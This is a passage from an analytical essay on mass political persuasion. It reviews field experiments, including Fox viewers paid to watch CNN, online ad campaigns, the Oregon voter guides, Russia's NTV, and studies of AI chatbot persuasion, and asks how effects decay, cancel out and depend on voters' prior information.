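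People also choose what to watch, and Republicans are more likely to choose Fox News, so comparing its viewers with everyone else would greatly exaggerate the channel's influence. Comparing places where the channel has different numbers avoids this error, but it measures only the effect on people who watch Fox News when it is easy to find and otherwise don't bother. It leaves out the effect on devoted viewers, who would find the channel at any number. Casual viewers are probably less sure of their politics and easier to persuade, so assuming that the whole audience is affected as much as they are could overstate the channel's total influence.

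Self-selection also limits how much a partisan channel can change the electorate as a whole. Most of its viewers already agree with it, and most of the people it could convert watch something else. The channel can still keep viewers who agree with it from drifting away, but this produces no visible change in their votes.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla avoided self-selection by paying people to change channels. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, who watched the channel for an average of 14 hours a week, and randomly offered about 40 percent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. CNN's coverage was far more critical of then-President Donald Trump. The trial ran for nearly four weeks in September 2020, and weekly quizzes checked that participants were watching. They averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or more than 20 hours in all. A university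 press release, Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022), describes the design and results, which Broockman and Kalla later published as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

The switch changed some beliefs but not others. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid group was 7 points more likely than the comparison group to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also rated Trump and other Republicans somewhat lower and came to trust Fox News less, though they did not trust CNN more. Their party loyalty did not change, and their attitudes on policing, race and climate change mostly stayed the same.

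These effects are several times larger than those of a typical advertisement, though they took more than 20 hours of viewing. Most of them concerned factual matters that the two channels reported differently. Broockman and Kalla call the channels' habit of leaving out news that hurts their own side "partisan coverage filtering". Viewers who had heard little about the government's mistakes in the pandemic learned about them from CNN and took them into account.

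When the payments stopped, the participants went back to Fox News. Three days later, their opinions still differed clearly from the comparison group's, but after two months the differences had largely disappeared. Kalla has called the later data inconclusive, so they do not prove that the effect fell to zero.

Broockman and Kalla argue that partisan channels continually replenish their viewers' beliefs. On this account, participants' views reverted both because they forgot what CNN had told them and because Fox News persuaded them back. Much of the decay that researchers measure may likewise come from people's usual sources restoring their earlier opinions. If so, how long an effect lasts depends heavily on what people hear afterwards. The effect of an outsider who interrupts someone's routine should then fade, but repetition may help a persuader who is part of that routine.

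The trial did not compare one week of CNN with four, so we cannot tell from it how much each additional hour contributed. Everyone in the trial had agreed to watch a different network for at least an hour a week, and the quizzes probably made the paid group watch more closely than they otherwise would have.

### Eight months of online advertisements

A much larger experiment did randomly assign people to months of political advertising. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues report it in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (2023). They worked with an organisation that wanted Trump to lose the 2020 election. The programme spent $8.9 million on online advertisements aimed at persuadable voters in five battleground states. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements over eight months.

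The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. This could matter in a very close state, but it is a tiny effect for 754 advertisements.

Decay could explain part of the result. If someone saw three advertisements a day and the effect of each had a half-life of four days, their combined effect at any moment would be about the same as that of 18 advertisements just seen. If some of the effect faded more slowly, as Hill and colleagues found in the 2000 election, the total would be higher.

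However, the experiment only partly addresses the worry about accumulation, because it measured whether people voted and not whom they voted for. American states publish who has voted, but ballots are secret. The advertisements were meant to change minds about the candidates, and they could have done so among people who were going to vote anyway. A small effect on behavior also doesn't imply a small effect on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that, in AI conversations, the two kinds of effect were uncorrelated, and the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. This evidence is about chatbots rather than advertisements, but it is a reason not to use turnout as a measure of opinion.

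### How long the effects of AI conversations last

On political questions, most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI system fades, though more slowly than that of a television advertisement. Two studies from 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, surveyed participants again after about a month. Between about a third and a half of the immediate effect remained.

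The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their participants had discussed a British policy issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about a quarter of an hour. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months later, 2,782 of them gave their opinions again:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95 percent confidence interval for the later effect |
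|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, AI's effect had shrunk to about one seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and almost a third of the original participants did not return. But people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and AI's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout.

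Skeptics can fairly call a loss of 11 points in less than a year a severe limit on mass persuasion. But the remaining 1.9 points are more than the 1.2 points that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured on a comparable scale immediately after showing people a presidential advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that because some effect survived, it is harder to argue that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

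The results also suggest that decay slows over time, as it did in the 2000 election. If 40 percent of an effect remained after the first month and it kept shrinking at that rate, only 1 percent would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14 percent remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough, since it combines studies with different issues and AI models.

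It is unclear whether conversation itself makes persuasion last. Someone talking with a chatbot has to read and reply, which is similar to the effort that produced durable change in the laboratory. But the effects of written text can also last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that opinion articles shifted readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Roughly half of the effect disappeared in ten days, and the rest was still there after a month. The share that survived was about the same as for the chatbots of 2025.

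Outside policy and voting, the follow-ups vary widely:

- **Conspiracy theories.** Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), had a chatbot argue against a theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the reduction was undiminished two months later.
- **Hostility between parties.** *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a brief chat to make people feel warmer towards supporters of the other party. After one week, only about 21 percent of the effect remained.
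- **Intellectual humility.** In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation that encouraged reflection raised people's scores, relative to a control group, on a measure of willingness to admit that they might be wrong. The study had 400 participants across both groups, and the effect was the same size after two weeks.
- **Moral judgments.** *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect that was at least as large after two weeks as at the start. The study had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers.

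One possible explanation is that persuasion lasts longer when daily life doesn't reinforce the old opinion. A person who feels warmer towards the other party soon encounters news and friends that encourage the old hostility, whereas someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may not hear it defended again for months. This is a guess based on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways, but it fits what happened to the Fox News viewers after they changed back.

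Changes in behavior may fade as well. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much people gave.

These follow-ups were designed to measure how much of a conversation's effect remains, not the effect of repeated conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research, noting that people may talk with AI many times. In the accumulation model, the total effect depends heavily on how often the conversations happen. If 40 percent of their immediate effect of 12.9 points survives each month, one conversation a month would build up to about 21 points. One conversation a day would build up to more than 400 points, which is impossible on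 a scale that ends at 100.

The second figure is impossible, so returns must diminish somewhere between monthly and daily conversations, but current evidence does not show where. A trial could measure this, and it would need far fewer people than the news-article experiment that Baum and colleagues judged infeasible, because the required sample falls with the square of the effect. If a conversation has four times the effect of an article, a sixteenth as many participants would be enough.

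## Opposing messages and the persuader without an opponent

If the polls end a campaign where they started, perhaps neither side persuaded anyone, or perhaps both did and each won back the voters it lost to the other, which we can call *competitive cancellation*. The difference matters for an *uncontested persuader*, whose audience hears no comparable opposing case. Having no rival gains this persuader nothing if messages don't persuade, but if they do persuade and rivals normally cancel them out, it keeps everyone it wins over.

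Suppose that candidates A and B would each get 50 percent of the vote if neither campaigned, and that either campaign can move 6 percent of all voters from the rival to its own candidate.

| A's campaign | B's campaign | A's share of the vote | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 50 percent | 0 points |
| Active | Active | 50 percent | 0 points |
| Active | Silent | 56 percent | 12 points |
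| Silent | Active | 44 percent | −12 points |

If side B stopped campaigning, side A would win by 12 points. But someone who saw only elections in which both sides campaigned would see a tie every time and might wrongly conclude that campaigning is useless.

### What a randomized trial measures

A randomized trial can detect effects that cancel out in the overall result. If researchers withheld all of A's messages from a random half of the voters while B continued sending its own, they would find 50 percent in the half that received A's messages and 44 percent in the other half, revealing the full effect of 6 points.

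Most trials add one message to a campaign already under way, so they measure the effect of one more message given everything else people hear. Suppose A gains its 6 points with 20 messages, each winning a fifth of the support it could still gain. The first message adds about 1.2 points, and a twenty-first would add about 0.01. A trial of the twenty-first message would detect no effect, even though A would lose badly without the first twenty.

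The near-zero average in Kalla and Broockman's collection of field experiments is therefore not evidence that opposing messages cancelled each other out. It could mean that the messages never worked, or that voters had already heard so much that one more contact made no difference. Kalla and Broockman's own explanation is closer to the second, since they argue that party labels and months of news leave a campaign little to add by the autumn.

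Cancellation is a more serious problem for Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram. They removed both parties' advertisements at once, so they compared the top two rows of the table, which are identical. Their separate estimates for each party's supporters are more informative, because those users mostly saw their own side's advertisements.

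If two powerful advertising campaigns were cancelling each other out, a candidate who advertised far more than the rival should gain a great deal. Sides and colleagues found that a large advantage in presidential television advertising gained a candidate half a point, which suggests that cancellation hides only a small effect there. But their comparisons don't show what happens when one side is silent, because even a badly outspent presidential candidate appears in the news and in debates, and has millions of supporters who argue the candidate's case to their relatives.

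### Hearing both sides in an experiment

Political scientists have tested competition between messages directly by giving people opposing *frames*. A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration over others. For example, a question about an extremist group's rally can stress free speech or the risk of violence.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked Americans about such a rally and about government spending on the poor. Some respondents heard a frame favoring one side, some heard the opposing frame, and some heard both. Those who heard only one frame shifted toward the side it favored, while those who heard both mostly took the side that fitted their existing values. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that earlier experiments had exaggerated the power of framing by leaving out the opposition that people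 meet in real politics.

This is good evidence for the skeptics' premise that opposing messages offset each other. It also shows that a message heard alone can have a real effect, and that competition removes it.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competing messages don't always cancel out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they varied the strength and number of frames on the extremist rally and on a plan to limit urban growth, having established beforehand which arguments people found convincing. For the growth plan, preserving open space was a strong argument in favor and economic cost a strong argument against, while doubts about voters' competence to decide the matter were a weak argument against. Strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. Strength mattered much more than repetition, and a strong frame usually beat a weak one even when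 people met the weak one more often. A weak argument sometimes pushed people further towards the other side.

A weak reply from a rival may therefore not be enough. The finding is partly built into the design, because "strong" frames were defined as those that people in a similar audience had found convincing. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a persuader can win an argument by flooding people with weak messages.

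In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the timing of opposing messages. They used the growth plan again, along with the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law. Opposing messages that arrived together neutralized each other. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated each message as it arrived tended to hold on to their first opinion and resist the later message.

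So two equally strong campaigns may not cancel out on election day if one of them speaks last. A rebuttal can also come too late to persuade someone who has already thought the matter through. If talking with a chatbot encourages this kind of thinking, speaking first could be an advantage too. That is a guess, since Chong and Druckman's participants read short assigned texts and did not talk with a persuader.

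### One independent television channel

Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999 is a rare example of one in which only some voters could see an opposing case on national television. NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three quarters of the population. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared election results in areas with different access to NTV. They argue that, after accounting for observable differences between areas, whether a place could receive the channel was largely accidental.

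Access to NTV lowered the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Turnout fell by 3.8 points, so some of the change probably came from people staying home. The 8.9-point drop is very large for a party that won only about 23 percent of the vote nationally, and it is about 18 times the half-point that an American presidential candidate gains from a large advantage in television advertising.

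We can read the result as the persuasive effect of NTV, or as what the government gained in places without NTV from having no opponent on national television. The second reading is more relevant to AI because it suggests that a dominant persuader's influence may depend heavily on keeping opposing messages from the audience.

In the 2009 working-paper version, Enikolopov and colleagues also looked at individual voters. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for opposition parties, even after the researchers accounted for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news, and larger among retired people, who watched much more television. These differences are consistent with competing sources weakening persuasion, but people choose their own news sources, so those who used several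 may have differed in other ways.

Russia in 1999 was unusually favorable to media influence. Unity was only a few months old, so few voters can have felt lasting loyalty to it. People also watch a news channel for hours, so it differs from an advertisement in more than its lack of competition. The few studies of independent media under authoritarian governments have found mixed results, so there is little reason to expect a 9-point effect from every new channel. Still, the case shows that mass communication does not always have minimal effects.

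### Rival AI systems

If both sides of a dispute use equally persuasive AI systems and reach the same people at about the same time, their effects may largely cancel out. We can estimate the effect of an imbalance from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders in text conversations. The table assumes that a voter talks with both sides and that the net effect is the stronger effect minus the weaker one.

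| What the voter hears | Net shift straight after | Net shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI on both sides | 0 points | 0 points |
| AI on one side, a human on the other | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| AI on one side, nobody on the other | 12.9 | 1.9 |

Subtracting a human opponent's effect from an AI system's may not predict the result of a direct contest. Sniderman and Theriault's participants relied on their values when they heard both sides, so the AI system's advantage might shrink. The two sides of an issue also aren't always equally easy to argue. The elite debaters in the study had helped choose its ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. An AI system arguing the other side of the same issues might have done worse.

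Two sides with equally persuasive systems may also reach audiences of different sizes. If both sides' systems shift people by 12.9 points, but one reaches 30 percent of voters and the other 10 percent, the side with the larger audience gains a net of about 2.6 points across the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign may therefore gain more from a larger audience than from a slightly better model.

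Experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about such contests, because they usually give each participant only one persuader. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a typical design. Researchers assigned each participant one of three American political issues, such as a $15 minimum wage. Participants then watched an unrelated video, watched a person argue for a position, or talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The chatbots argued for immigration or against the minimum wage, and no chatbot replied from the other side. These trials measure how well an unopposed persuader can sway people who are paid to take part.

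In at least one exception, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after interacting with two AI advisers on opposite sides than after interacting with one. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the answers to these claims. A question such as how much immigration a country should allow has no agreed answer to measure accuracy against, so we would want to know how far opinion moves in each direction.

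A better test would copy Sniderman and Theriault's design with chatbots. Some participants would talk with an AI system arguing one side, some with a system arguing the other, some with both, and some with neither. Varying the time between the two conversations would show whether a rebuttal still works a week later.

### Suppliers that choose which side AI argues

One worry is that rich campaigns, companies and governments will have the best AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues describe another danger, which would remain even if everyone had the same access. If the most capable systems beat the best human advocates, both sides in a dispute will need them. The companies that build these systems decide which positions the systems will argue for. A company could therefore favour one side, and power would pass from the people who use persuasive AI to the people who supply it.

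Suppose a model will argue for a new tax but not against it. Both campaigns pay the same price for the model, but the tax's opponents have to rely on human persuaders. The rough figures above would put them 5.6 points behind in each pair of conversations, before any of the effect faded.

A supplier could also let the model argue both sides but make it slightly worse at one, which would be harder to notice than a refusal. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI persuaders to messages of roughly 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, to match the human debaters. These systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones. The study examined why AI persuades, but the result suggests that a company could weaken one side just by making the model's answers shorter and slower. Each campaign would see only its own conversations and might never learn that the other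 side's were better. Outsiders could detect the difference by testing the same model on both sides of many issues, if they had access to the version the public uses.

How much power this gives a supplier depends on the alternatives. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* assigned models from all four companies to argue both a typically liberal position and a typically conservative one. With several comparable suppliers, a campaign that one turns away can go to another. The danger is greater if one company is far ahead, if the leading companies share the same political preferences, or if a government tells all of them what their models may say.

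Hackenburg and colleagues raise supplier control as a possibility but do not test it in their experiments. They also describe how AI could spread influence more widely. If it makes skilled persuasion cheap, small charities and local activists could compete with organisations that employ professional advocates. That benefit would also depend on suppliers letting their models argue for these groups.

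### Will someone always answer?

Skeptics can reply that in an open society no persuader goes unanswered for long. Parties, journalists, interest groups and friends all supply rebuttals, and anyone with a phone can look them up. This reply is strong for public messages, because a campaign sees its rival's television advertisement the day it airs and can answer it in front of much the same audience.

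Private conversation is harder for a rival to answer, because the rival has to know what the persuader said and then reach the person who heard it. A chatbot can give each user a different argument, and nobody else sees the exchange unless the user shares it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that election campaigning in India and Brazil relies heavily on messaging apps, and that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. In their study, participants were largely unable to tell which of a persuader's claims were false, so we cannot count on listeners to catch false claims when no rival corrects them.

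Even so, a rival who hasn't seen the conversation can make the general case against the tax, and most voters will hear some of it during a prominent campaign. Political canvassing has always taken place in private, and Kalla and Broockman found that it changes few votes in general elections. Chatbot users can also ask for the opposing view or put the same question to another company's system. Chong and Druckman's work on timing suggests that a later rebuttal often wins, but for the same reason a persuader could save its private conversations for the day before the vote.

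The skeptics' reply is weakest where it assumes that people will hear a rebuttal because one exists. The Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment could have watched CNN at any time, but they learned much of what Fox left out only when researchers paid them to switch. A person who asks one trusted chatbot about politics may similarly hear few opposing arguments, even when many are available. And on many questions, nobody has a strong reason to argue the other side. A proposed change to a town's zoning rules, unlike a presidential candidate, may have no opponent with money and staff.

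## Unfamiliar issues and poorly informed audiences

Voters know far less about a town's zoning rules than about a presidential candidate, so they should be easier to persuade about zoning even if someone argues the other side. Much of the evidence for minimal effects comes from presidential general elections, where people have heard a great deal about the candidates before any experiment begins. The small effects there may reflect what voters already know rather than stubbornness.

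### How earlier information dilutes a new argument

Suppose a person's opinion of a proposal is the average of all the considerations they have taken into account, each scored from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). Anna has two considerations and Ben has twenty, and both have an average of 40. A campaign then gives each of them the same new argument, scored 100.

Anna's new opinion = (2 × 40 + 100) ÷ 3 = 60

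Ben's new opinion = (20 × 40 + 100) ÷ 21 ≈ 42.9

Anna moves 20 points and Ben moves fewer than 3, although both accept the argument completely. More generally, if someone holds *n* considerations with an average of *m*, then *k* new arguments worth *a* each produce

shift = k(a − m) ÷ (n + k).

Bayesian statistics gives the same formula for a person who starts with no opinion and treats every piece of evidence as equally reliable, so Ben is behaving quite reasonably. A researcher who tested the argument only on people like him might wrongly conclude that they resist persuasion.

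Ben would have to hear ten such arguments to move as far as Anna did after one. Leaflets rarely have room for that many, but conversations do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems without limits on length or speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If every claim were new to the listener and equally strong, Anna would move 57 points and Ben 39, so Ben's extra knowledge would protect him much less than it did against a single argument. Real conversations can't be that effective, because a well-informed person has heard many of the claims before and few people can absorb 37 facts in 15 minutes.

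### Four different kinds of unfamiliarity

People may have little to go on for several reasons, and these don't always occur together:

- A new issue is one on which people have had no time to form a view. The coronavirus was new in early 2020, but everyone was talking about it, so people accumulated information quickly.
- A low-salience issue may be old, but it seldom comes up. In 2008 Oregon voted on whether to exempt improvements to property worth up to $35,000 from building permits. Permits were not new, but few voters had much reason to think about them.
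- An ill-informed audience knows little about a subject that other people know well. The online advertising programme that Aggarwal and colleagues studied targeted voters with low or moderate political information during a presidential race that dominated the news.
- A contest without a party cue gives voters no party label to guide them. In Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary, even people who followed the race closely could not choose by party, because candidates in a primary share one.

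A party label can influence a voter as much as many facts. If Anna gives it the weight of ten considerations, she has the equivalent of twelve, and the new argument moves her 4.6 points instead of 20. An ill-informed voter may therefore be hard to persuade in a race between a Democrat and a Republican.

Ill-informed people are also hard to reach. John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but accept fewer of them, so those in the middle may change their minds most. Some invented figures show how this can happen:

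| Audience | Share who receive the message | Share of receivers who accept it | Share persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed | 10 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Moderately informed | 50 percent | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| Well informed | 90 percent | 5 percent | 4.5 percent |

In a survey experiment, everyone receives the message, so the poorly informed group would appear the most persuadable, with 50 percent persuaded. A campaign that first had to get their attention would persuade only 5 percent of them.

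### Biden and Trump in 2020

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested how prior information affects persuasion during the 2020 presidential race, when voters had watched Donald Trump as president for four years and knew less about Joe Biden. They randomly assigned close to 100,000 survey participants to read messages for or against one of the candidates, or no messages. Messages about Biden moved the margin between the candidates by about 4 points, or about 2 points of vote share, while messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5 points (interview with Kalla in Grossmann 2022, *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*).

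Broockman and Kalla also found that praise for Biden moved Republicans as well as Democrats towards him, and that strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. This is evidence against a rival explanation they tested, which they call "partisan intoxication". It holds that voters increasingly reject information that conflicts with their party loyalty as election day approaches, so praise for Biden should win back wavering Democrats but leave Republicans unmoved.

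Specific messages were also more persuasive than vague ones. One of the most effective messages listed reforms that Biden had helped pass with Republican votes. Kalla said that much of the Democratic messaging before the election had consisted of vague attacks on Trump. Campaigns may therefore have looked less persuasive than they could have been, because they told voters little new about Trump, the candidate voters knew best.

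Participants answered straight after reading, and Kalla warned against expecting effects of the same size in a real campaign. The comparison also involves only two politicians, and opinions of Trump may have been firmer because people felt strongly about him rather than because they knew more. Still, both sets of messages concerned the same election, party labels and kind of audience, so the comparison is better evidence for the role of information than one between different contests. Broockman told The Ringer that the information account also fits the finding that campaign outreach becomes less effective near election day, but partisan intoxication would produce the same pattern.

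### Ballot measures, minor offices and primaries

The best field evidence comes from Oregon's 2008 general election. A political group called Defend Oregon mailed most households a guide recommending how to vote on twelve ballot measures. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2012) randomly chose 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to go without, then compared the official vote counts.

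The guides shifted the margin on ten of the twelve measures by 2.5 to 6 points in the direction the group wanted. Turnout did not change, and voters were no more likely to fill in that part of the ballot, so the guides must have changed how people voted. Two measures the group opposed failed by 2.1 and 1.0 points, and Rogers and Middleton estimate that both would have passed without the mailing.

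These effects amount to between 1.25 and 3 points of vote share, roughly 10 to 20 times the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found for contact in general elections. Rogers and Middleton estimated the cost at $1.84 for each vote added to the margin, or less than $4 for each voter who switched, whereas Sides and colleagues estimated about $365 per vote for presidential television advertising. The difference is partly because one mailing could influence twelve decisions.

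The guides probably worked partly for reasons other than the measures' unfamiliarity. The measures had no party labels, and the most common version of the guide looked even-handed. Oregon also votes entirely by mail, so people could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them, before its effect had time to fade. The guides did not discuss candidates, so the experiment does not show that the same mailing would have failed for them.

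In Sides and colleagues' study, the same advantage in television advertising gained about 17 times as much vote share for a candidate for state treasurer as for a presidential candidate. Party labels are usually present in races for minor offices, so this suggests that unfamiliarity helps a persuader even when voters can see the candidate's party. Campaigns for treasurer also run fewer advertisements, so each one makes up more of what voters hear about the race.

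The evidence from primaries is mixed. Working America's canvassers raised support by about 11 points in the Philadelphia primary, far more than in any general election they worked on, but that was a single contest. Coppock and colleagues found that presidential advertisements worked no better during the 2016 primaries than during the general election. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump had been famous for decades, so their ads were a poor test of how people respond to unfamiliar candidates.

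### AI conversations on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Conversations with AI seem to follow the same pattern. Lin and colleagues ran experiments on three national elections and on a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. The figures below give the gap, on a 0-100 scale, between people whose chatbot argued for one side and people whose chatbot argued for the other. If both sides persuaded equally well, the effect of one conversation was about half that gap.

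| Subject | Participants included | Gap between opposing conversations | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American presidential race | All | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | All | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential race | All | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure | People without strong views | 22.7 points | 17.0 to 28.5 |

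The gap between 22.7 and 2.9 points overstates how much the topic matters, because the 22.7-point figure leaves out everyone with strong views on the measure. The 2.9-point presidential figure includes committed supporters of both candidates. Many of them talked with a chatbot that favored the candidate they already preferred, so their support could not rise much.

Lin and colleagues instead used a control group to measure the effect on people with strong views on psychedelics. Chatbots moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. Both effects exceed the whole gap in the presidential experiment. The exact sizes are uncertain, since only 99 strong opponents took part and the interval for their shift runs from 6 to 24 points.

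The psychedelics measure was probably unfamiliar in all four ways. It was new to most voters, got far less attention than the presidential race, was about a subject few people knew much about, and had no party label on the ballot. So the experiment can't show which of these made people easier to persuade.

Unfamiliarity alone has a harder time explaining the Canadian and Polish results, because both elections were prominent national contests with party labels. One possible explanation is that some candidates were new. Mark Carney had entered electoral politics in Canada only that year, and Karol Nawrocki, a historian, had not run for national office in Poland before. But American voters may simply be more firmly attached to their parties.

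How much a person knows about an issue also seems to matter, but less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The smaller lead among knowledgeable people could mean that AI persuaded them less, that humans persuaded them more, or both. AI's lead varied more between the ten policy issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points, though the study does not show whether it was largest on the least familiar ones.

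Some people consult chatbots on subjects they know little about. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters preparing for the midterm elections said they relied on chatbots for minor races that got little news coverage. A man in Nashville used them to learn about local candidates but not House or Senate candidates. This evidence comes from interviews, not a survey, and other voters used chatbots for more prominent races. But someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure candidate is already paying attention to it, and campaigns usually struggle to get that attention from ill-informed voters.

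Thin coverage also leaves a chatbot with less material. When a voter in West Virginia asked ChatGPT about a Senate candidate's views on immigration, it replied that the candidate had published little detail on the subject. In a race for county commissioner, a candidate's own website may be almost the only source, so one answer based on it could make up most of what a voter knows about the candidate.

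### Opinions that are easy to change back

Skeptics can reply that an opinion formed on little information is just as easy to reverse. The averaging example partly supports them. Suppose Anna and Ben now hear an opposing argument worth 0. Anna falls from 60 to 45, losing three quarters of the first persuader's gain. Ben falls from 42.9 to 40.9, losing about two thirds of his much smaller shift. Anna still ends 5 points above where she started, while Ben ends less than 1 point above.

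A persuader on an unfamiliar issue can therefore still have some effect after a rebuttal, though much less than an experiment with one message would suggest. In a long campaign, people will hear more arguments and the issue will become familiar. This may partly explain why the early persuasion that Kalla and Broockman measured faded before election day. Lin and colleagues' figures for the psychedelics measure come from straight after the conversation, so they don't show how much of the change would have lasted through weeks of public argument.

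The reply that opinions on unfamiliar issues are easily reversed is weaker when people decide only once and never hear the opposing argument. A ballot measure needs a majority only when the votes are counted. If it passes because of a mailing or a chatbot's answer, the law remains in force even if voters later forget why they supported it. Easy reversal is therefore a better reason to doubt lasting changes in public opinion than to doubt influence over obscure votes.

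### Opinion about AI

People may not have settled views on AI itself, at least on questions of detail. AI is a prominent subject, and many people use chatbots often enough to judge whether they are useful, but that experience doesn't help them much in deciding who should pay when an AI system causes damage or whether outside auditors should inspect new models. Party cues may also be weak. In a September 2026 survey cited by NPR, Democratic and Republican voters used chatbots for election news and voting at similar rates. This is only a hint, because people in both parties can use the same product and still disagree about how to regulate it.

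If these opinions are unsettled, a single argument should move people much further on AI liability than on abortion, and many people should answer the same question differently if asked again a few months later. Researchers could test both predictions with ordinary surveys. The companies that supply chatbots also have a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, so people who ask a chatbot about regulation may get much of their information from an interested party. On the averaging account, the chatbot's answer would influence people less once they had heard more about the issue and the political parties had taken clear sides.

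## Epistemic vigilance and the claim that people are hard to fool

Anna and Ben, the two listeners in the averaging example, accept every new argument completely. The skeptics' fourth premise is that real listeners don't, because they check who is speaking and whether the claim is plausible. If these checks work well, a persuader with a bad case should do worse than one with a good case, however much text a machine can write for the bad one.

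### Why listeners should have evolved to check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, named these checks and explained why we would expect people to have them. Listeners want information that is true and useful, but speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and do best by saying whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. If people believed everything, speakers would often gain by misleading them, and listening could do more harm than good. Natural selection would then favor people who ignored what others told them. Since humans depend on communication for almost everything, Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to filter messages evolved together with the ability to exchange them.

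We can put the argument in a formula. Let *p* be the share of messages that are honest, *b* the benefit of believing an honest one and *c* the cost of believing a dishonest one. If a listener believes a share *t* of the honest messages and a share *f* of the dishonest ones,

average gain per message = ptb − (1 − p)fc.

Suppose that 70 percent of messages are honest, and that a listener gains one point by believing an honest message and loses three by believing a lie. Someone who believes everything loses an average of 0.2 points per message and would do better to ignore every message. Someone who believes 80 percent of the honest messages and 30 percent of the lies gains an average of 0.29 points. Filtering makes listening worthwhile even though three lies in ten still succeed. The evolutionary argument is therefore good reason to expect that people filter what they hear, but it doesn't show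 that they stop most deception.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Hugo Mercier used animals to illustrate the basic argument, which he credits to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. In his examples, communication works when a signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the jumping is reliable evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs. A human foetus, by contrast, has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. It and the mother compete over resources by both producing large amounts of hormones, and neither gains from the escalation.

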